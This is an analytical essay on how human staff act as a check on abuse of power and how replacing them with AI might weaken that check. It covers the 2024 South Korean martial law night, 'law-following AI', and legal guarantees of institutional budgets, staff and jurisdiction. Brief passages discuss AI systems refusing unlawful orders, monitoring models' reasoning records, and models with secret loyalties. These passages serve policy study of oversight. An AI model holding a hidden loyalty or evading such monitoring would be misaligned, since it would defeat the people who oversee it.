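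There is a stronger case that Colonel Kim's refusals changed the outcome. Won estimates that they delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. According to IACL-AIDC Blog's *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (2024), soldiers broke into the Assembly building at 12:34 a.m., one minute before the Speaker took the chair. Without the delay, and with everything else unchanged, they would have been inside by 11:54 p.m., about an hour before the vote. But Kim seems to have been applying an ordinary check on flights, without having to judge whether martial law was legal. Software that required a stated purpose could have rejected the same three requests, at least until someone with authority switched the requirement off.

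People outside the chain of command also slowed the soldiers. Thousands of citizens surrounded the building, and parliamentary staff barricaded the doors and windows. A security officer held on to two soldiers as they pushed past (Park, 2026, *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*). Barricades would not have stopped soldiers willing to shoot, but Won writes that the soldiers tried to avoid violence and fired no shots at citizens. This widespread reluctance may have mattered more than any single officer's decision, and robots would not have it unless someone built it in.

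At the election commission, troops reportedly stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, and they took no servers. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) reported this story, and the claim that a commander beat a major who questioned the orders, from an opposition lawmaker's press release.

Other officers did as the president asked. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for acts that included sending the troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. The Constitutional Court removed the police chief from office for carrying out orders he knew were unlawful, Newsday reported. Everyone involved in a failed coup has a reason to describe hesitation as refusal, and his lawyers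 had argued that he defied the president three times. According to Asia Business Daily's summary of their case, the first time was when he heard about the plan in advance, took no action and went back to his office to rest.

The case supports a modest form of the second step, because some people resisted, many delayed, and the delays probably mattered. It doesn't support the third, since the prospect of resistance did not stop Yoon from giving the orders. A leader who gave up the idea beforehand would leave little trace, so one failed attempt cannot show how often that happens.

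Rank seems to have mattered too. An opinion column, Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, observes that generals mostly tried to carry out the orders while field commanders balked. On this evidence, a government that automated its lower ranks and left a few senior people in charge of the machines would keep the people more likely to carry out such orders. One night in one country is weak support for a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a human at the top is a sufficient check.

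### Damage without a bad ruler

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that AI would damage institutions even if nobody gave an unlawful order. They describe damage to expertise, to decision-making and to the ties between people.

An institution keeps its expertise partly by passing it from one employee to the next, who learns the job and adapts it to new circumstances. If an AI system takes over the job instead, that handover stops, and the remaining staff may lose skill too.

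Hartzog and Silbey illustrate how AI can damage decision-making with an imaginary tax notice. The government tells you that you owe $100,000 and puts a claim on your house. When you object, officials say that their new AI system found the debt. They say they don't know exactly how, but assume it makes no errors. Because nobody can state the rule the system used, you cannot contest it, and the officials cannot notice that it is bad and change it.

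They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors. The warning was a system error. They write that AI systems have "no skin in the game" and no motive to challenge a superior's decision. Petrov's case is a better argument for having people check machines than for having them check rulers, because the machine made the mistake and no superior had ordered an attack.

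The evidence on human ties is weaker. In one survey they cite, 54 percent of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague judged the sender less creative, and 42 percent judged the sender less trustworthy. This describes irritation at work, which falls far short of the collapse of an institution. Part of their wider case also depends on flaws such as invented facts, which better systems might reduce, though their points about handing on knowledge and explaining decisions do not depend on AI making mistakes.

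Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he objects that they seem to compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, so they would be choosing between imperfect AI help and none. The same comparison applies to the Solomon Islands court with a backlog of 800 cases, where the alternative to an AI judgment might be years without one.

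Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the online law journal Jotwell, describes Perlman as weighing costs against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution against a loss that might be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes more sense for an institution whose staff would take decades to replace than for a trial it could end next month. Perlman's objection has less force against O'Keefe and colleagues, who need only show that real officials have sometimes refused orders or leaked information, and so do not need to idealise the civil service.

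### AI that follows the law

The fourth step assumes that AI will obey its controller, but developers could build it to refuse some orders. Under a proposal called law-following AI, governments would use systems trained to obey the law and not just instructions. Such a system would have no career or physical safety for anyone to threaten. It could also leave better evidence than a human official does. *Policy ideas* points out that AI systems "think out loud" and create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders.

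Someone still has to decide which laws the system must follow and how certain it must be that an action is illegal before refusing. In Seoul, the question of legality had to be decided within hours, and the police chief's lawyers noted that even the Constitutional Court took three months to rule on martial law. A president could also obtain a biased legal opinion and have the system treat it as the law, or order a new version that is less likely to refuse. Records help only people who are allowed to read them, and much military and intelligence work is secret.

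Another difficulty is that copies of one AI model tend to make the same decision. Suppose an unlawful plan needs ten officers, all of whom must act, and each has only a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89 percent.

Ten copies of a model with the same 20 percent chance of refusing might all refuse or all comply, which would leave the chance of stopping the plan at 20 percent. To do as well as the officers, the model would have to refuse 89 percent of the time. Good training might achieve that. Real officers also copy one another, so their advantage is smaller than the formula implies. A government could also buy its systems from several developers, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends for the military, so that one flaw or secret loyalty would not affect them all.

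Independence also makes lawful orders more likely to be blocked. If each of the ten officers wrongly blocks 2 percent of lawful orders, together they block 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

### When refusal does harm

People who argue for keeping human staff as a check tend to cite the times staff refused orders and overlook the abuses staff commit. At Abu Ghraib, soldiers committed the abuses that other soldiers exposed. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI, if a government can control it, is attractive partly because it does not take bribes, build its own power base or challenge authority out of personal conviction. This would be useful both to a government that wants to remove corrupt officials and to one that wants to remove principled ones.

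Staff can also resist decisions that their superiors are entitled to make. Horwitz gives the example of *New York Times* reporters who protested in 2020 against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department. The publisher then dismissed the editor. Horwitz considers this a failure to respect roles within the institution, and he views anonymous protest letters from White House staff the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is a proper check. Researchers can measure how often staff block lawful and unlawful orders, but deciding how many blocked reforms are worth one prevented abuse requires a value judgment.

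Friction may harm a country more when it has powerful rivals. A state that insists on human soldiers and analysts could lose to one that does not. *Policy ideas* accepts that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy does not survive, so it favours safeguards that do not much reduce capability or slow adoption. The objection is serious for air defence, where a delay of seconds can matter. It is much weaker for a food-safety inspectorate or a family court, because a foreign power gains no advantage when a human inspector reads the file before closing a restaurant.

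The bodies that oversee the government may need more AI of their own. Suppose restaurant owners appeal against one closure in five. If an inspectorate closes 500 restaurants a year, the court receives 100 appeals, and if an automated one closes 5,000, the court receives 1,000. With the same judges and no new tools, most owners will wait years. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether courts should get AI tools sooner than the executive does. A minimum number of judges is compatible with that, but a rule that people must do a fixed share of the court's work could prevent it.

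### A headcount, a share of decisions or a power to refuse

A headcount requirement is poorly suited to protecting refusal. If an AI system may sign an unlawful closure order, the restaurant closes even if all 100 inspectors refuse to sign. Dilution makes it easier to bypass them, because the more AI units the inspectorate has, the less it needs any particular inspector. A headcount requirement protects disclosure somewhat better, since each additional person who sees an order might report it, but the optimiser can prevent this by hiding orders from the inspectors.

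Requiring people to make a set share of decisions would come closer to preserving the check, but it leaves a gap. If people must decide half of all restaurant closures, the president can send his opponents' cases to the half that AI decides. The rule would have to cover every decision of a given kind, such as every closure or every use of force.

The four steps most directly support giving someone the power to refuse at a point that the order cannot bypass. Colonel Kim had something like this power over flights, but he could only delay the helicopters, which eventually got through. The person at that point needs to know what the order is for and to be protected from punishment. South Korean law did not clearly provide that protection. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, reports that the law still requires soldiers to obey official orders. The defence ministry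 first proposed letting soldiers refuse clearly illegal orders without repercussions. After opposition politicians warned that soldiers might abuse this right and disrupt the chain of command, a revised text let them raise objections when they disagreed about an order's legality. An objection puts the disagreement on record, but a superior may still overrule it.

Even a right to refuse fails if the optimiser can keep asking until someone agrees. Suppose each inspector has an 80 percent chance of refusing to sign an unlawful closure, four times the officers' rate. If one signature is enough and the optimiser can ask ten inspectors in turn, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The rule therefore has to make the first refusal binding unless a court overturns it. Someone other than the optimiser also has to choose which inspector receives each file, for example by lot,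 because otherwise the optimiser will send every doubtful case to an inspector who always signs.

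## Legal texts that guarantee budgets, staff, jurisdiction, information and enforcement power

Constitutions and statutes have contained capacity constraints for centuries. Most bind a legislature or a government, which often acts like an optimiser, looking for ways to get what it wants without breaking the wording. Some of these attempts ended in court, so we know which wordings worked. The most important details are who must provide the input, how the text sets the amount, and who can sue if it is not provided.

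### Pay that can rise but not fall

The US Constitution guarantees federal judges "a Compensation, which shall not be diminished during their Continuance in ...". Alexander Hamilton gave the reason in *The Federalist 79* (May 1788): "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." Some state constitutions, including that of Massachusetts, already guaranteed judges "permanent" salaries, but Hamilton reported that legislatures had sometimes evaded this guarantee. He rejected a fixed sum because a salary that looked extravagant in 1788 might be far too small fifty years later. Congress may therefore raise a sitting judge's pay but not lower it.

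James Madison wanted to forbid raising judges' salaries as well as cutting them, because he feared that judges would defer to Congress whenever it was considering a raise. He suggested allowing for inflation by tying salaries to the price of wheat. Gouverneur Morris, another delegate, objected that the value of wheat could change too, and the convention sided with him.

In the 1970s, judges and other senior officials received an automatic pay rise every October, and in four consecutive years Congress passed a law to cancel or reduce it. Thirteen district judges sued under the clause. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could cancel a rise before it took effect but not afterwards. The president had signed the 1976 law on 1 October, hours after a 4.8 percent rise took effect, so the law cut the judges' existing pay and was unconstitutional. The 1978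 law was valid because he signed it on 30 September, one day before a 5.5 percent rise was due. The Court also held that the clause makes no exception for cuts that treat everyone alike, rejecting the government's argument that the freeze was fair because it also covered members of Congress and senior officials. Judges do have to pay the same non-discriminatory taxes as other citizens, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Hatter*.

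The clause works well partly because anyone can tell whether a salary has been cut, and partly because each judge has a personal claim to the money. Every federal judge also had an interest in the outcome, but the Court applied an old rule that an interested judge must hear a case that nobody else can. The clause's protection is narrow, though. If prices rise by 7 percent a year and Congress grants no increases, a salary loses about half its purchasing power in ten years without being "diminished". The clause also covers only judges' pay, so Congress could keep paying every judge in full while cutting the money for clerks and leaving vacant seats unfilled.

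### A percentage, or whatever is "necessary"

Some Latin American constitutions protect the whole judiciary by reserving a share of public money for it. Article 177 of Costa Rica's constitution requires the draft budget to give the judiciary at least 6 percent of the ordinary revenue expected that year. If that is more than the judiciary's basic needs, the budget must show the difference as a surplus, and the legislature decides what to do with it. Guatemala's constitution sets a lower floor of 2 percent but requires the money to be paid in advance in monthly instalments. Without that schedule, a finance ministry could comply by approving the full sum and releasing it in December.

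A percentage is as easy to check as a salary, but the protection it gives depends on what the government counts as "the judiciary". In Costa Rica the judicial budget also pays for prosecutors, public defenders and the investigative police. Even without AI, a legislature that wanted to weaken the judges could dilute their share by funding more bodies from that budget, and still meet the 6 percent floor.

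European Union law mostly guarantees resources without setting figures. Article 52(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires each member state to give its privacy regulator the people, money, premises and equipment "necessary for the effective performance of its tasks". Article 70 of the AI Act of 2024 requires "adequate" resources for the national authorities that will enforce it. It goes further than the GDPR on staff by requiring a sufficient number of permanently available personnel with in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and other fields, though it doesn't say how many are sufficient. An AI system could hardly count as "personnel", so the article leaves less room to replace staff with AI than a general promise of resources would.

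The invented food-safety inspectorate can illustrate the choice between words and numbers. Suppose that its 100 inspectors are the right number for the businesses they cover, and that 1 percent of state revenue currently pays for all of them.

| Wording | If the number of businesses doubles | If state revenue falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 inspectors | 100 | 100 |
| At least 1 percent of revenue | 100 | 80 |
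| As many inspectors as are "necessary" | 200 | 100 |

A legal duty to provide "necessary" staff sets the right number in both cases, but only if whoever works it out is honest. A government that wants 60 inspectors instead of 100 can argue that better software has made the other 40 unnecessary. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking Article 52(4), but it would have to show what effective performance requires, and the government controls most of the evidence. If the law set a minimum of 100, the Commission would only have to show that there were fewer than 100 inspectors.

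In January 2025 the Court did at least rule that states must give regulators more resources if complaints require it, and that a large number of complaints is not in itself grounds for refusing to handle one. Austria's privacy regulator had refused a complaint from a man who filed 77 of them in about 20 months. The AI Act relies more on publicity. Every two years, each government must report on its authorities' money and staff and assess for itself whether they are adequate.

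A drafter can combine a numeric floor with a duty to provide what is necessary. The floor could stop the optimiser from arguing the number down, and the duty could raise it as the work grows. Comparative studies can test whether authorities under either kind of rule receive what the law guarantees.

### Central banks as judges of their own needs

The European Central Bank (ECB) has dealt with the vagueness of "necessary" by giving the institution itself a large say in what it needs. EU treaties forbid governments to influence national central banks. The ECB infers that governments may not starve them of money either, and it applies this doctrine to countries that have yet to adopt the euro. Its latest review, the *Convergence Report, June 2026*, sets out what financial independence requires:

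- A government may not determine the central bank's budget unless the law guarantees the bank the means necessary for its European tasks.
- It may not reduce the bank's capital without the bank's prior agreement, or order a one-off payment of profits to the state.
- If losses push the bank's net equity below the capital its statute requires, the state must restore it "within a reasonable period of time".
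- The government may not impair the bank's ability to "employ and retain the qualified staff" it needs, or influence its staff policy. Changes to the law on pay require close cooperation with the bank.

On capital reserves, the ECB's reason is that the central bank is best placed to assess what it requires. This takes the argument about sufficiency away from the party that would like to spend less. It also invites empire-building, because any agency that sets its own budget has a motive to set it high. The arrangement suits central banks better than it would suit a food-safety inspectorate, since they earn their own income and usually hand money to the state. (The American consumer-finance bureau also has a source of money outside the annual budget, though this did not spare it a fight over funding in 2025.)

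National law can fall short of the doctrine. In June 2026 the ECB found that none of the five countries it reviewed had fully compatible legislation. Such a finding does not annul a law. The treaties require governments to consult the ECB on drafts of such laws, and it can object then, but once a law is passed, someone has to challenge it in court.

All of these duties fall on governments. The staff rule therefore does not stop a central bank's own managers from replacing economists with an AI system, and it would even prevent a worried finance minister from interfering. The GDPR has the same effect because it lets each privacy regulator choose its own staff. Such provisions restrain an optimiser in the finance ministry, but they shield one that runs the institution itself from government interference.

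### Taking away the right to hear a case

In 1867 the US Congress gave federal courts wider power to free people held unlawfully, with a right of appeal to the Supreme Court. The army, which then governed much of the defeated South, arrested a Mississippi newspaper editor, William McCardle, to try him before a military commission for articles it considered incendiary. He appealed, and the Supreme Court heard full argument in March 1868. Before the justices had met to decide the case, Congress repealed the right of appeal over the president's veto.

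McCardle's lawyer argued that, although the repeal was worded generally, everyone knew its purpose, and that Congress had in effect ordered the Court not to give judgment in one particular case. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless dismissed the appeal in *Ex parte McCardle* in April 1869. The Constitution gives the Court appellate jurisdiction "with such exceptions, and under such regulations, as the Congress shall make", and Congress had made an exception. The chief justice wrote that the Court was "not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature".

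Congress had not touched the Court's budget, its justices or their salaries, so the case is good evidence that protecting an institution's money and staff can leave its jurisdiction exposed. It also counts against a rule that forbids only changes intended to weaken an institution. If the justices would not examine the motives of a legislature that had debated its reasons in public, an outsider will struggle to prove the motives of an optimiser. A safer rule would forbid any narrowing of what the institution may decide, whatever the reason. The Court lost less than it seemed to, however, because the repeal covered only appeals under the 1867 act, and the Court noted that an older route for such cases was still open.

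### Penalties that a government cannot ignore

South Africa's constitution protects enforcement power more firmly. Section 182 gives the Public Protector, an ombudsman, the power to investigate misconduct in government, report on it and "take appropriate remedial action". The last phrase became important after the government spent public money on additions to President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. In 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that some of the additions, including a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run, had nothing to do with security. She directed Zuma to repay a reasonable part of their cost. He did not, and the National Assembly passed a resolution absolving him.

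Two opposition parties took the matter to the Constitutional Court. Zuma's side had treated the Public Protector's findings as recommendations, which would have left her able only to give advice. In March 2016 the judges ruled unanimously that her remedial action is binding unless a court sets it aside, so the president had to comply or challenge it in court. The treasury later calculated that Zuma owed about 7.8 million rand, and he paid.

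It helped that people outside the institution could sue, because there would have been no ruling if only the president or the National Assembly had had that right. The text still leaves two gaps. An ordinary statute can shape how the Public Protector's powers work, because the text grants them "as regulated by national legislation". A timid office-holder could also leave them unused.

### What "all records" means

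Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse inside American federal agencies. The 1978 statute that created them gives each one access to "all records" and other material available to the agency that relate to its programmes. But in 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the inspector general of the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs, citing other statutes that restrict who may see wiretap recordings, grand jury evidence and consumers' credit information.

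The department asked its Office of Legal Counsel, whose interpretations bind the executive branch. In July 2015 the office largely agreed with the FBI. It concluded that officials could share these kinds of records with the inspector general for many, but not all, investigations. The secrecy laws were specific, and the office thought the words "all records" were not clear enough to override them. The department's own lawyers had therefore decided what its inspector general could see. The inspector general had no obvious way to take the question to court and had to ask Congress for help.

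Congress responded in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. Inspectors general now have "timely" access to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. Previously, any secrecy law might defeat the right, and the inspector had to show that it did not. Now the agency must find a law that names the inspector. The word "timely" also matters, because an agency can defeat an investigation by handing over everything two years late.

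Inspectors general still face some exceptions to their access to records. Those outside the Justice Department need the attorney general's approval to see grand jury evidence. The attorney general can also stop the Justice Department's inspector general from pursuing certain sensitive matters, but must give written reasons, which go to Congress. Inspectors also lose their access if the president dismisses them, as happened to many in January 2025.

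The dispute shows why drafters should be wary of broad words. A food-safety inspectorate with a right to enter "all premises" might find that an older law on trade secrets or military bases takes priority. The optimiser could then limit the right of entry without repealing anything, by having a lawyer find the older law and interpret it generously.

### New York's law against replacing staff with AI

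None of these provisions was written with AI substitution in mind, except perhaps the AI Act's reference to personnel. New York's LOADinG Act addresses it directly. Its first version, the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), barred state agencies from using automated systems in ways that caused employees to lose their positions or transferred their existing duties. It also barred the "transfer of future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". For decisions affecting people's benefits, rights or safety, it required review by a trained person with authority to change the result.

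Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, and the legislature has since rewritten it three times. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces the changes:

| Date of the change | Whose jobs and existing duties the law protects | Future duties | Human review of decisions about the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | State agency employees | Protected | Required |
| February 2025 | The same | Dropped | Dropped |
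| December 2025 | Also school districts and public universities | Not restored | Partly restored |
| February 2026 | Also counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges | Not restored | Dropped again |

Neither version of the human-review rule took effect, nor did the bar on transferring future duties. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), forbids any use of AI that results in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of an employee, including a cut in wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. It also forbids transferring "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. The whole scheme expires on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews it.

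The ban on transferring duties is stronger than a guaranteed headcount. If the inspectorate were a New York agency, its managers could not let software take over deciding which violations go to court, even if they kept every inspector on full pay.

But dropping future duties made dilution possible. If the agency added 900 AI units to carry out 45,000 new inspections, the original wording would probably have prohibited it, because employees ordinarily do inspections. The current wording probably allows it, as long as people keep their own 5,000. Retirements create a similar problem, because the law does not require an agency to fill vacant posts. While colleagues cover a retiree's work, it still counts as work that employees currently perform. But if a hiring freeze leaves it undone for a year, the agency could argue that nobody performs it any more and give it to an AI system. No court has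 ruled on either point.

The definition of AI narrows the law further. The original definition covered almost any software that helps to make decisions. The definition that the New York State Assembly passed in 2025 covers a system only if its use may "directly impact the public", and it excludes basic automation and simple if-then rules. An AI system that took over an agency's internal bookkeeping and replaced all its bookkeepers might therefore fall outside the law.

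### What the unions wanted and what it costs

When the first version passed, the head of the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a large public-sector union, said that AI would "supplement, not replace" the workforce, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Passes First in the Nation Legislation to Provide Oversight and Assessment*. The New York State United Teachers (2025), which supported the expansion to schools and local government, argued that human decisions should take precedence over automation when a decision could alter someone's life.

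The second argument is the one that matters for institutional capacity, and the current law supports it less well. The teachers' memo credited the February 2025 amendment with requiring human review of AI decisions, but the amendment had deleted that requirement. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) more accurately describes the present law as a protection for employees. The law still keeps people in charge of decisions they already make. But someone applying for a new benefit, which no employee has ever administered, has no right under this law to a decision by a person.

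The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that governments gain most from AI when they move routine work from people to machines. It expects managers to read the undefined terms broadly and keep AI away from anything that touches an employee's duties, because an agency that guesses wrong faces a legal complaint, while the benefits of guessing right are spread over millions of citizens. That is a reasonable prediction about cautious officials, but the institute's figures are less relevant. It cites an AI assistant that raised customer-support agents' productivity by 14 percent and a British trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In both cases people kept their jobs and used AI to do them faster, which New York's law may well permit.

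The Empire Center, another think tank critical of the unions, gives better examples. New York's road and bridge authorities replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automatic tolling, which also reduced travel times and air pollution. State agencies employed about 43,400 people in office and clerical roles in 1988 and 14,700 in 2023, as computers took over typing and filing. The Empire Center was criticising the broad 2024 version, and some of that technology would count as basic automation under the current definition. Still, a strict ban in 1988 on transferring duties might have preserved thousands of typing jobs at the public's expense.

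The strength of this objection depends on the job. Nobody relies on a toll collector to refuse an unlawful order, and little institutional memory disappears with the job. An official who decides whether a family loses its benefits exercises judgement that the state may want to keep in human hands. The law treats both employees alike. A narrower rule could protect decisions that affect people's rights while allowing typing to be automated. That would be closer to what the deleted human-review provisions did.

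The Manhattan Institute found no case under the LOADinG Act in court rulings or in the decisions of the state board that handles public-sector labour disputes. Some complaints may be pending, because they usually stay private until the board decides them, often more than a year later. The nearest example is a complaint that the union CSEA filed against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office in September 2025, before the law covered counties. CSEA alleged, under its contract and collective-bargaining law, that automated systems had taken over the entry of case data and reduced its members' overtime. Under the LOADinG Act, the lost overtime would not count as partial displacement, because the text refers only to non-overtime hours. The union would have to argue that the office had transferred an existing duty and that software for entering case data has a direct impact on the public.

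## Comparative studies and surveys: whether guaranteed resources arrive

Court rulings show what a guarantee means, but only a comparison of many countries can show whether guaranteed resources usually arrive. Comparative researchers distinguish de jure protection, which is what the law says, from de facto protection, which is what happens in practice. Most study independence from interference, and fewer study capacity. The two overlap when a government interferes by withholding money or dismissing staff.

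### Courts with strong guarantees on paper

Feld and Voigt's *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003) introduced separate indicators of de jure and de facto independence for countries' highest courts. In their account, politicians want independent judges to make their own promises credible, but also want to take that independence back when the judges disagree with them. The de jure indicator scores the legal rules, while the de facto indicator scores what happened under them, including how long judges actually stayed in office and whether their pay and the court's budget kept up with inflation. The de facto indicator therefore covers some of the inputs that a capacity constraint would protect.

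Across 57 countries, faster economic growth was associated with judicial independence in practice (de facto) but not with independence guaranteed by law (de jure). Voigt, Gutmann and Feld's *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* confirmed this with newer data. The direction of causation is uncertain, since growth also makes it easier to pay judges. But if legal guarantees reliably produced independence in practice, both indicators should have had a similar relationship with growth.

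Studies that directly compare the two kinds of independence find little connection between them. *Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence* summarizes these studies, some of which found a weak positive correlation and others a weak negative one.

In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), James Melton and Tom Ginsburg recorded which of six protections each country's constitution contained, including a declaration that judges are independent, long terms of office and a ban on cutting judges' pay. They compared these with a score for de facto independence that combines several existing ratings. Only the rules on how judges are chosen and removed made a difference, and those worked in combination. A pay guarantee like the American one did not predict independence. One plausible reason is that a government that can dismiss a judge has no need to cut the judge's salary.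 The study did not test the narrower question of whether pay guarantees protect pay.

All these correlations could mislead because countries choose their own guarantees. Suppose a guarantee adds 10 points to a court's independence on a 100-point scale. Without it, courts score 80 in countries with restrained governments and 40 in countries with a history of interference. If only the second group adopts the guarantee, its courts rise to 50, and a researcher comparing the two groups will find a negative correlation between the guarantee and independence, even though the guarantee helped.

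Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as a long tradition of not interfering with judges. It doesn't remove the effect of a change of government. If a new democratic government rewrites the constitution to include the guarantee and also stops telephoning judges to pressure them, the estimated effect of the guarantee will include the effect of ending those calls.

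### How often central bank governors lose their jobs

Research on central banks makes a similar comparison, with a simpler measure of practice. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index of the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries. They scored each bank's statute on the governor's term and grounds for dismissal, who decides monetary policy, the bank's official objectives, and the limits on its lending to the government. They compared these scores with the turnover rate, the number of times a year the bank changes its governor.

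Argentine law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign when a new government or even a new finance minister took office. From 1950 to 1989 the turnover rate was 0.93 a year, so the average governor lasted about 13 months.

Greater legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where the turnover rate of central bank governors was the better predictor. The obvious interpretation is that statutes matter where governments generally obey them.

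Anyone can count turnover without asking the bank or the government for an opinion, but it is an imperfect measure, because a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan later studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job. Some of the link between turnover and inflation therefore reflects governments replacing governors who had failed to control inflation, rather than turnover causing inflation.

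Davide Romelli's newer index, which covers 155 countries up to 2023, shows large gains in central banks' legal independence since the original index, especially in the 1990s. But it measures statutes, so it cannot show how many of the new terms of office are honored after a change of finance minister.

### Privacy regulators with a right to what is "necessary"

The EU's privacy regulators are closer to the drafter's problem, because the GDPR has guaranteed them resources since 2018. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with their staff, usually the head of each regulator, an official responsible for international cooperation and another responsible for complaints or investigations. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) covers all 27 member states, so no country was left out through non-response.

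The European Commission's first review of the GDPR found that data protection regulators' combined staff grew by 42 percent and their budgets by 49 percent between 2016 and 2019, a period that includes the regulation's first year and a half. By 2023 almost all the regulators had grown further, and only one member state had reduced its regulator's budget.

Nevertheless, most regulators told their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), that they did not have enough staff, money or technology. Twenty called their funding insufficient. Based on FRA's breakdown, nine appear to have been satisfied with their funding and only five with their staffing.

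The most likely explanation is that work grew faster than resources. An official at one regulator told FRA that complaints had risen by 80 percent in two years. A regulator whose staff grew by 42 percent while its complaints grew by 80 percent would have 21 percent fewer officials per complaint (1.42 ÷ 1.80 = 0.79). Such dilution can happen without any AI units, and even if a government never cuts anything. New EU laws also added duties, such as supervising a border database of millions of travellers' biometric data, often without providing more money.

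The shortage affected some tasks more than others. The GDPR requires regulators to deal with every complaint, and people whose complaints go unanswered can sue. Many regulators therefore put complaints first and cut back on advising lawmakers, informing the public and opening investigations on their own initiative. Some told FRA that they could not investigate risky uses of data unless somebody complained. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, regulators neglected other duties in favour of the one that outsiders could enforce. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny of its own databases could benefit from this without giving the regulator any orders.

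Funding also did not always enable regulators to hire the people they needed. Several said they could not match private-sector salaries for lawyers and technologists. In some countries, they had to recruit through general civil-service competitions, which tend to attract generalists who need training on the job.

The GDPR's duty to give regulators enough resources probably helped to raise them, but every member state came under it at the same time, so there are no similar countries without the duty for comparison. Regulators had also complained of shortages under the previous law, when FRA studied them in 2010 and 2014. Their money increased under the GDPR but did not keep pace with their work.

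### National audit offices

National audit offices check how governments spend public money, which gives governments a motive to keep them weak. The newest global survey of these offices, formally called supreme audit institutions (SAIs), is the *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023) by IDI, an organisation that supports them. IDI received answers from 166 offices. The offices' international association has 195 members, according to its working group INTOSAI WGEA (2024), which implies a response rate of about 85 percent.

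| Question | Share of audit offices |
|---|---|
| Do not have enough money | 47% |
| Have adequate staff, in both numbers and skills | 37% |
| Have experienced government interference in their budget | 44% |
| Have full access to the information they need | 46% |

Interference in an office's budget includes cutting its proposal, holding back payments and releasing money late. Offices that reported enough money were more likely to have adequate staff (60 percent, compared with 10 percent of those that reported a shortage).

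Access to information has worsened the most. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* (2026) notes that 70 percent of offices reported full access in 2017. IDI considered whether pandemic emergency laws explained the decline, but offices that had audited pandemic spending had about the same access as those that had not. Access was better in countries where officials generally apply the law impartially.

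### When the agency itself reports the shortage

Every agency has a reason to say it is short of money. The privacy regulators were responding to an EU review that could put pressure on their governments, and audit offices in poorer countries depend on donors who may read the survey. An honest official may also overestimate the need, because someone who works on a backlog of complaints all day sees the harm of leaving them unanswered more clearly than the value of a school the same money could build.

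These answers are therefore poor evidence of how much money an agency should have, although they are more reliable when an agency says something against its interest. More than half of the audit offices said they had enough money, so agencies do not always complain. Four privacy regulators said they had sufficient money and technology but not enough staff, which is more informative than a general complaint because it specifies what they lack.

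Changes over time are also informative if the reason to exaggerate stays about the same. Audit offices had as much reason to complain about missing records in 2017 as in 2023, so exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 70 to 46 percent. Some answers also describe facts an outsider could check, such as whether the finance ministry released the money late.

The bias can also run the other way, because an audit office whose head fears dismissal may report no interference. IDI's finding that 10 percent of heads had experienced undue interference could therefore be an underestimate.

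### Workload, delay and quality

A drafter who doesn't want to rely on an agency's opinion of its own needs can look at its workload. Suppose that a privacy regulator has 50 officials who each decide 80 complaints a year, and that it receives 5,000 complaints. It decides 4,000 and adds 1,000 to its backlog. If it started with no backlog, it has 2,000 undecided complaints after two years. Courts often estimate the resulting delay as

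undecided cases ÷ cases decided per year × 365,

which here gives 183 days. The same figures imply that the regulator needs 63 officials to keep up (5,000 ÷ 80 = 62.5). The calculation turns the vague word "necessary" into a number that a court could enforce.

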